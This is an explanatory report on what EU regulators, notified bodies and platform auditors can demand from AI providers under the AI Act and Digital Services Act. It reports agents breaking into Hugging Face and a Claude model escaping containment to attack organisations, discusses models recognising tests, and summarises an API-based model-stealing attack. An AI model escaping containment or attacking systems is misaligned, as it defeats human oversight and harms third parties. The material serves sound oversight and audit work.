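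In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of commercial models through their public APIs. Those APIs returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, so the team could reconstruct the full list of scores. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The matrix is only a small part of a model, but the attack shows why a provider might hesitate to offer logits to everyone. The provider could instead offer them only to approved auditors.

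Full probabilities also reveal most of what the auditor could learn from the final hidden state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows why. If token i has probability pᵢ and a reference token has probability p₀, then

log pᵢ − log p₀ = (wᵢ − w₀) · s

where s is the final hidden state and wᵢ and w₀ are the rows of W for the two tokens. With h suitable differences of this kind, the auditor has s up to a linear transformation. A probe that only adds up weighted activations works equally well on the transformed version, because it can learn different weights.

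This may matter for lie detection, where nearly all the benefit of access came from a hidden layer close to the output. Goyal and colleagues gave their probe only an eight-number summary of the probabilities before adding that layer, so they did not test whether the full list would work as well. If it would, an auditor could get much of the benefit from an API that returns every token's probability. The auditor would still need the activations to get information from earlier layers, such as the one that helped expose manipulated answers.

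## What the EU can demand from providers of general-purpose models

An auditor who wants to fine-tune a proprietary model or see its activations usually needs the provider to agree. For general-purpose models on the EU market, the European Commission can order the provider to give such access. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act.

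### From a request for documents to a fine

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are some exceptions for open models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

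None of these duties limits how differently a model may treat men and women. The Commission could hardly use these powers to investigate the hiring model's six-point gap unless the discrimination were widespread enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would suit this case better.

The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation the provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

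The next step is an evaluation of the model itself, which Article 92 of the AI Act allows on two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to show that the information is insufficient. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. In either case, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

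The condition about documents matters most for less capable models. If the provider of such a model said that its training summary was complete and supplied detailed records to support this, the Commission would have to explain what the records leave open before it could demand access to the model. Detailed records give less protection to the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the Commission can often describe its concern as a systemic risk, and the condition then does not apply.

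The AI Office may hold a second structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access. This dialogue can cover the provider's internal tests and safeguards, which would help the AI Office decide what access to ask for.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the provider to meet its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Documents alone are not enough. If the provider offers commitments in a further dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

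Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies to providers that give false answers, refuse access or fail to carry out a required measure.

A provider that expects an evaluation to reveal a serious breach might prefer to refuse access and pay the fine, since the maximum fine for refusing is no higher than the maximum for the breach. These articles don't let the Commission seize the weights. Its power to keep a model off the market is probably a better way to compel access.

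### The access that the Commission can order

Article 92 gives little detail about what an evaluation involves. It lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and came into force on 10 August. Article 2 of that regulation lists the kinds of access that a decision may include.

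| Access | What it could add to an audit | What a provider might object to |
|---|---|---|
| API | Enough queries to estimate rates, at a speed the Commission sets | Little, since the Act names APIs |
| Source code | How the product routes queries, filters answers and instructs the model | Little, since the Act names source code |
| Model weights | Gradients, fine-tuning, and tests on computers the provider does not control | The Act does not name weights, and a copy could leak |
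| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the public product runs the audited version | Servers are not part of the model |
| Inspecting and changing the system state during use | Reading and steering activations, or changing hidden instructions | The regulation does not define "system state" |
| Internal access, including everything employees have | Versions without safeguards, and the company's own testing tools | Employees can see a great deal besides the model in question |

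The Act mentions source code but not weights, which is a little odd because the code that runs a large language model can be fairly short and reveals little about what the model has learned. For most claims that need white-box access, an auditor would much rather have the weights.

Under the item about employees, access "may include but is not limited to" every level that employees have, so the Commission may ask for more access than employees have. If no employee could read a particular activation because nobody had built the tool, the Commission could still argue that the provider should make it readable. The provider would reply that its duty to give access doesn't require it to build anything. That reply seems stronger when the provider would have to write new software than when it only has to switch off a filter.

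The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The ban covers several of the obstacles that lower capability scores, such as rate limits and safety filters. A provider could defend a constraint by arguing that its effect was minor, or that an evaluation of the ordinary product should include its usual filters.

The Commission can order the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, but only to the extent necessary for the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It may not always want to, because logs are also evidence. If nobody records which version of the model answered each query, the Commission cannot easily refute a provider that later disputes the result, so it would need to keep its own complete record. A provider might also object that it uses the same logs to detect theft of the model's weights. The words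 "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise, such as recording that someone used the system but not what they typed.

### Whether the list goes beyond the Act

An EU implementing regulation can fill in the details of the law it implements but cannot add to it. To resist an access decision, a provider could argue that Article 2 adds to the law.

Article 92 seems to cover weights, because it gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and the weights are most of what the model is. The article mentions source code after the word "including", which normally introduces an example rather than a complete list. The power to inspect and change the system state is also fairly easy to defend as a technical means of examining the model.

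The wording covers hosting infrastructure less clearly. The Commission could argue that it gets access to the model through the servers, or that it has to inspect them to know which model the public uses. A provider could accept a check of which weights the servers load and still refuse wider access to its data centre.

The provider can probably object most strongly to broad use of employee-level access. An engineer may be able to open other models, unrelated research and colleagues' messages, whereas Article 92 covers one model at a time and does not mention staff. Unlike the UK assessment notice, Articles 91 to 93 contain no express power to enter premises or interview employees. The Commission can ask written questions under Article 91, but interviewing an engineer is often the quickest way to learn that a document is misleading.

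Even if the list is valid, the Commission has to justify each decision, and access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would find it hard to justify demanding weights just to learn whether a provider had a copyright policy, but could do so much more easily when investigating whether fine-tuning could restore a dangerous ability. Another paragraph of Article 2 refers to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the Act's objectives. Providers will prefer that word because it sets a stricter test, and they could argue that a secure API for probes and steering makes a copy of the weights unnecessary.

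A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision. Unlike an appeal against a UK assessment notice, this challenge does not normally suspend the duty to comply, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it. A ruling two years later would do little for a company that had already handed over its weights, so the main dispute may well be over suspension.

The regulation's rule on interim measures may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than its access list. The rule lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and a provisional case that the provider has broken the Act. But Article 101 of the Act authorises only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a provider could argue that a temporary ban is neither. Article 93 does let the Commission restrict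 a model, so the Commission might then have to show that this article already gave it the power to impose the ban.

### Who may use the access

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this access, which excludes researchers, campaign groups and rejected job applicants. A company that builds products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint with the AI Office, but it cannot examine the model itself.

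The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Every expert must have relevant expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

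To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. Experts have to declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

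These rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Apollo Research, for example, has tested models with OpenAI, and few organisations have learned to evaluate frontier models without working with the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to consider recent contracts but does not make them disqualifying. However, the Act's requirement of independence from "any provider" is strict, and a company facing a fine has a strong incentive to interpret it literally.

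The Commission will also need its own staff who can use the access, because a right to inspect weights is of little use to an office that lacks the computers to run them or the specialists to interpret the findings. According to the headline of a report by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on safety. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the EU would seek more evaluation capacity, to be operational by 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

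### What the Code of Practice asks for

Outside evaluators can also get access under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers may sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The provider appoints the evaluator, but does not have to in some cases, for instance when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluator gets its access from the provider and does not have the Commission's powers.

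The Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the term clearer:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

They believe these levels correspond to different standards of appropriate access in the Code, though they expect the standards may change. They also treat time separately from the level of access. An evaluator with the weights and one week may learn less than one with an API and two months.

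The access levels help readers interpret an evaluation report. Evaluators with AL1 access can record failures and estimate how often they occur, but they usually need AL3 access to support a claim about mechanism.

The Commission can reach roughly AL3, but only by combining its Article 92 power to access the model with its Article 91 power to obtain most of the documents about it. An evaluator under the Code has to negotiate for both the access and the documents. If the provider offers AL1 and calls it appropriate, the evaluator can decline the job or, if the contract allows, publish its complaint. Only the AI Office can treat the shortfall as a possible breach of the Act.

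The office is deciding who counts as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The proposed scores would make it harder for a provider to choose a weak or friendly evaluator, but they would not give evaluators deeper access to the model.

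### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began by asking selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September. The Commission did not name the developers. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

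Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient.

That judgement does not by itself permit a compliance evaluation. Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, so the Commission has to consider the answers to its formal requests first. If those answers are also inadequate, it will have a much better case for demanding access to the models. It could skip the formal requests by investigating a systemic risk instead.

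The scientific panel helped write the office's questions to the companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

By early December, formal investigations looked likely. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had not yet used its evaluation power in these cases, and no court had tested the access list.

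Opening proceedings would begin the process that can lead to a fine, but it would not be a finding that either company had broken the law. The Commission can evaluate a model before or after proceedings open. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. Before it fines a company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes.

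### Models that never reached the market

Both companies can argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for those activities before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the office would not enforce the Act during testing but said the Act applied once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

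The official's position fits poorly with the Act's usual trigger, which is supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of business. Breaking into someone's servers does not closely resemble that. The argument for the position is that a company should not escape scrutiny because the model that did the damage had not yet been sold. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission, but the Act's definition of such testing was written for planned trials of AI systems, and the break-in at Hugging Face was unplanned.

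Another argument concerns the models that these companies do sell in the EU. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release or use. The Commission could therefore ask whether the company's risk assessment for a marketed model took proper account of dangerous internal testing. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger than one based only on the effects of the escape, at least where the model involved was an earlier or later version of one on the market.

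The Commission may not be able to get access to the model that mattered most. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If that model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot evaluate it under Article 92. It could examine a related public model, but a finding about one model is weak evidence about another. It could also ask about the internal model under Article 91, if the answers were necessary to assess the provider's compliance for a released model.

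Andrš argues that models which companies never release may still fall under the Act. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the law, supports this for some internal uses. Under the recital, the rules should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only runs experiments might be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for a public product, or produces its training data, might not be. The answer could depend on what the company's staff used the model for, which an outsider has no good way of knowing.

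### Testing an absence claim

The Commission can use its power to investigate systemic risk to verify, for example, the claim that a marketed model escapes a specified test environment in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without an escape would support that claim with 95% confidence.

API access might be enough if the provider were honest, but an agent's run can take hours, so the regulation's clause on performance and throughput determines which claims are practical to test. At two hours each, 3,000 runs take 6,000 hours of model time. If the access decision requires the provider to support 250 runs at once, the Commission can finish in a day. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs, or about 100 days at the same speed.

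Deeper access makes the result more informative because evaluators can also fine-tune the model and steer it away from recognising the test. If they run the model on their own computers, the provider cannot spot their queries. They would still have to confirm that they received the right weights. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could compare these with the weights used to serve the public.

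All this would support a claim about the tested model, tasks and environment, but would not prove that the model cannot escape. The Commission could truthfully say that a wide and well-equipped search had found no way for it to do so. That is much better evidence than a provider's assurance, and a cautious regulator might reasonably act on it.

### Testing a process claim

Suppose a company tells the Commission that it has listed every containment breach and changed its procedures after each one. To check this, the Commission needs incident reports, dated versions of the company's risk assessments, and the instructions that staff followed before and after each change. The model's weights are almost useless for this purpose. The Commission can request the documents under Article 91 if they are necessary to assess compliance.

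The documents can show that the company rewrote a procedure, but to learn whether staff follow it, the Commission would need records of later tests showing, for example, who approved each one and whether the model could reach the internet. It could also use its access to the infrastructure to check that the new barriers exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident, so these routine checks are probably the important ones.

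A list of "every" breach is hard to verify because it also claims that there were no others. Sampling would help little. If a company had run a million tests and left five breaches off its list, a random sample of 3,000 logs would have only about a 1.5% chance of including any of the five. Searching all the logs for unexpected outgoing connections would work better, provided the company had kept complete logs and handed them over. An organisation that the model had attacked might have its own records, but Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the organisation would have to volunteer them.

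An evaluator who had worked inside the company for several months would be more likely to notice what the documents omit. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on such embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether embedded evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether companies should warn them about new training methods. It also asks what evaluators may publish, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate to protect their independence.

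The proposal resembles the employee-level access in the implementing regulation, but it adds access to staff and a long stay, which Article 92 does not clearly provide. The Commission could include some of this in an evaluation by its appointed experts and use Article 91 for the rest. It would still need the company's agreement for models outside the Act and for conversations that no article compels.

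## What EU authorities can demand for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. A system is the product people use, which may be built around another company's model. It is high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

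An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or biometric identification. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of one, if the product is covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and needs an outside assessment.

A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document this assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. A tool that only converts résumés to a standard layout might qualify for this exemption, but one that rejects applicants is very unlikely to. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm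 Paul, Weiss.

### When the duties start

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and many national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed the duties in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products.

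A system that is already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the date exempts every later copy of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling a hiring system before December 2027 could avoid the duties for years by avoiding significant design changes. This may be difficult if the system runs on another company's model, because model companies regularly retire old versions. An authority could argue that moving to a new model is a significant change, because bias can differ between versions.

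Article 74 of the EU AI Act, which gives authorities much of their access, has applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the duties that these powers are meant to enforce do not apply to hiring companies until 16 months later. If an authority asked such a company for its technical documentation in December 2026, the company could lawfully have none.

### Who checks a system before it is sold

Before a hiring or credit system goes on sale, its provider assesses it and writes technical documentation to demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements. Nobody outside the company has to check the system before then.

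Some other systems need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Among the uses in Annex III, this currently concerns only biometric systems. Even for those, the requirement applies when the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications are not available, according to the German engineering association VDE. For AI in products such as medical devices, the product's own safety law determines whether the provider needs an outside assessor, and adding high-risk AI does not by itself create that need.

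Under the Act's *Annex VII*, published by the European Commission, a notified body gets access in stages:

1. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests of its own.
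3. Once it has exhausted all other reasonable means and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including the relevant parameters.

The last stage amounts to white-box access, so a notified body could use it to investigate a claim about mechanism. It will probably reach this stage rarely, because a provider can object that one more test would answer the question. The notified body also has access to the premises where the provider develops and tests the system, and it carries out periodic audits. Both are good ways to check process claims. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, so the certificate should continue to describe the product on sale if the provider reports honestly.

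Providers choose their own notified body, which gives these bodies a reason to be lenient. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one. If a notified body finds the training data inadequate, it must refuse the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

### What an equality body can obtain

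Suppose that in 2028 a small software company begins selling employers a system that screens résumés. The system sends each résumé, with instructions, to another company's general-purpose model through an API, and turns the reply into "advance" or "reject". Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software company is the system's "provider" because it sells the system under its own name, and the employers are "deployers". Several women complain to the national equality body that the system rejected them because of their sex.

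Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. It used to let them request documents directly, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they must request documents from that authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer where necessary and hand them over without undue delay. An equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask a company directly.

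Under the new route, the equality body depends on another office, and those offices may vary in quality. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, also counts 208 fundamental-rights bodies and warns that each authority could interpret the Act differently.

The documents should show whether the software company tested for sex bias, which résumés it used and what gap it found. If they contain no such test, the equality body has good evidence for a process claim against the company. If they do contain one, the body still has only the company's word that the test took place as described.

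If the documents are not enough to establish whether the company or an employer broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. The authority must do this within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Article 77 does not specify the number of queries or whether the provider may know which queries are part of the test, so the equality body would be wise to raise both points in its request. With enough pairs of résumés, the test would support a claim about rates, such as a six-point gap in favour of men. The authority could check for manipulation by repeating part of the test under a cover identity.

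A measured gap may be enough for the equality body, as it was in the Dutch case about Facebook's job ads. But the body must keep the documents it obtains confidential, so the women who complained may never see them.

### Documents and data first, source code last

The market surveillance authority has to establish whether the software company met the Act's requirements. The Act requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, and to prevent and correct them. It sets no maximum gap between men and women. A six-point gap is evidence that the company handled bias in its data badly, but the authority also needs to know what the company did.

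Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act gives the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used to develop the system, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) points out that the Act does not explain when access is relevant or necessary. Article 74(12) mentions APIs only as a way to read the documents and data remotely, and does not give the authority a right to query the model.

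The authority can use the testing data to rerun the company's bias test. If the company reported a gap of one point and the authority measures six, either the report was wrong or the system has changed since. The authority can ask for dated records to find out which, and it can inspect the company's premises without notice if it doubts the records.

The data may no longer exist. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou recount that critics of the draft Act raised this problem and warned that keeping datasets for inspection could conflict with data protection law. The conflict is sharper for sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Omnibus lets providers process such data to detect bias, but they must not let "other parties" access it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. An authority investigating racial bias could therefore find that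 the most useful labels are gone, or that the company cites the access rule to withhold them. The authority could reply that its own right of access takes precedence, but the text does not settle this. Sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so the women's case avoids this problem.

Under Article 74(13), an authority can demand source code only as a last resort. It has to make a reasoned request, and the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have found that testing and other checks based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient. Either finding is enough, so the authority does not have to try every conceivable test if the ones it has tried could not answer the question. A notified body that wants a model's parameters, however, must show both that it has exhausted other means and that they were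 insufficient.

In the résumé case, the authority has a fairly good argument for seeing the code. Its tests show a gap, but not whether the cause is the software company's instructions or the other company's model, and each company has a reason to blame the other. The code would show the exact instructions, the model version that the system requests and the rule that turns a reply into a verdict. The authority could then change one part at a time. If deleting an instruction to assess "cultural fit" reduced the gap from six points to one, the authority could reasonably conclude that this instruction accounts for most of the gap. It still would not know why the model rates women lower on fit. The software company could try to avoid the request by disclosing its instructions first, since the authority might then no longer need the code.

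Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, whereas Annex VII expressly refers to trained models and their parameters, so it is hard to argue that "source code" in Article 74 includes them. The authority could instead use its general market surveillance powers, which Article 74 leaves intact and which include reverse-engineering samples. With a hosted model, however, the authority has no copy of the weights to reverse-engineer.

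### When the system runs on another company's model

The software company cannot give the authority more access than it has. It can send résumés to the model and read the replies, which leaves gaps in most of the claims the authority might want to make:

| Claim | What the authority can establish | What it cannot establish without the model company |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The gap between men and women in the system's verdicts | Whether the model shows the same gap in other companies' products |
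| Absence | A limit on the gap for the tested occupations and version | Whether the limit still holds after an unannounced update |
| Identity | Which model version the system requests | Which weights produced the replies |
| Mechanism | How the instructions and scoring rule affect the gap | Which internal signals or training data cause the rest |
| Process | How the software company tested its system | How the model company tested for bias |

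The software company also has no training data to hand over, and it may argue that it needs none. For systems developed without training a model, the Act's data-quality rules cover only the testing data. The authority could answer that the system depends on a trained model, even though another company trained it.

Article 25 addresses the problem through contracts. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added a fine for breaking this rule. A useful agreement would keep a fixed version of the model available for testing, require notice of updates, and let the provider pass the model's bias test results to authorities. But the Act's only standard for this help is "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A large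 model company could say that its API and standard documentation meet that standard, and a small customer would have little power to insist on more.

A company that turns someone else's finished system, such as a general chatbot, into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original maker must then help that company by disclosing known limitations and giving it technical access for testing, unless the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Article 25 contains no such exception for companies that supply a model.

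If the authority still cannot get the model information it needs to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, it must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, and it must give reasons for its request. The AI Office then enforces access to the information and, within 30 days, supplies whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

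This procedure covers "information" related to the model, and the AI Office decides which information is relevant. The authority could ask the office to run the paired résumés while recording the model's activations, and to send back the results. But Article 92 would probably not allow such an evaluation over bias in one hiring product, and thirty days would be very little time for a new evaluation. The authority is more likely to receive documents, perhaps the model company's bias tests, a description of the training data and a record of updates. These would help it explain the gap, but it would have to trust the model company's account.

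The AI Office has much more power when one company makes both the model and the hiring system. The office alone then supervises the system. It can order the company to explain the system and give access to it. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU and ask staff for oral explanations, and it can impose daily penalties if the company obstructs an inspection. The office has no express power to enter premises or interview staff when it supervises general-purpose models. Credit scoring by a bank is an exception because the national financial supervisor normally oversees it, even if the bank developed both the system and the model.

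In the résumé case, the national authority can act without knowing why the model treats women differently. The software company's documentation must show that its system complies, and the software company is still responsible for this if the model company tells it too little. The authority can require the software company to correct the system or take it off the market. The model company can keep supplying the same model to other hiring firms unless it has broken its own duties under the Act.

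## What platform auditors can demand under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires "very large" online platforms and search engines to open their data, computer systems and offices to an outside auditor every year. A service is "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it. The AI Act's rules on hiring systems apply to different companies. There are 28 such "very large" services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

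The Digital Services Act's audit requirement covers very large online platforms such as LinkedIn, but not a small company that sells résumé-screening software. If LinkedIn's job recommendations steered women away from better-paid posts, an auditor could treat this as a risk to fundamental rights that LinkedIn had to assess and reduce.

The DSA gives different outsiders different access:

| Who | What they can demand | Claims this could support |
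|---|---|---|
| A firm the platform hires (Article 37) | Data, documents, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises | Process and rate claims, and claims about mechanism if the firm runs its own tests |
| The Commission (Articles 40, 67, 69 and 72) | Information, inspections, and access to databases and algorithms | Potentially all six kinds |
| A vetted researcher (Article 40(4)) | Data for an approved study of systemic risks | Mostly claims about past rates |
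| Other eligible researchers (Article 40(12)) | Data already public on the platform | Existence and rate claims about public content |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first generative AI service to get this status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer prompts by searching the web.

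It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the search function's EU users at 159.1 million and note that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. They see a case for including the chat function, because Article 34 of the DSA requires a provider to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the service itself. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. For example, if ChatGPT takes the wrong closing time for polling stations from a web page, the error is within the audit's scope. If the model gives the same answer without searching, OpenAI could argue that the error is outside the scope.

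The DSA can also reach AI features inside other designated services, such as Grok on X and the AI Overviews in Google Search.

The first audit report on ChatGPT may not be ready until about January 2028. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has a year from then to finish.

### What a hired auditor can demand

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which must be independent and have relevant expertise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the auditor's work. Before the audit starts, the platform has to describe its internal controls, hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and explain its algorithms. Article 5 then requires the platform to give the auditor access, without undue delay, to all data necessary for the audit and to its IT systems,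 testing environments, staff and premises. It must also help the auditor run tests.

This access goes further than the access a national authority gets to a hiring system under Article 74 of the AI Act, which does not include an express right to query the model. It also extends to relevant subcontractors, which could help when a platform runs on another company's model. Article 5 does not mention weights or source code, but an auditor could demand either by showing that it is necessary for the audit. If the platform refuses, the auditor can record the refusal as a breach, because auditors must assess in every audit whether the platform cooperated.

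The regulation does not let the auditor assume the platform is honest. It defines a "misstatement" as any omission, misrepresentation or error, intentional or not, in what the platform reports or in the testing environment it provides. If LinkedIn gave its auditor a test copy that recommended jobs more evenly than the live site, that would be a misstatement even if an engineer had only forgotten to update the copy. The auditor must estimate the risk of missing such a misstatement and plan its work accordingly. The regulation does not specify how to find one, but the auditor could run the same test accounts on the live site or use one of the identity tests described earlier.

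For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", each of which requires a "reasonable level of assurance". The regulation defines this level as high but not absolute and gives no percentage. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change its conclusion, in numbers or in words. A numerical threshold is easier to test. Suppose the threshold is that no more than 1% of users who report illegal content fail to get a receipt. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen reports, all with receipts, would support that claim at 95% confidence. The auditor could not calculate a sample size from a threshold such as "receipts generally arrive".

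Article 10 requires every audit to include some analysis of algorithms. It requires tests of them, meaning measurements or experiments, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary. Doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism or from outside signs of problems, such as reports by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The rule is somewhat circular, because an auditor that has never tested an algorithm will have fewer reasons to doubt it.

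Article 12 forbids the platform to interfere with the size of an auditor's sample or how it is chosen. The sample must be representative and, where appropriate, account for personalisation and groups such as minors. The report must justify the sample. These rules stop a platform from picking favourable cases, but the auditor would still need check queries or covert accounts to detect whether the platform treats the auditor's queries differently from other users' queries.

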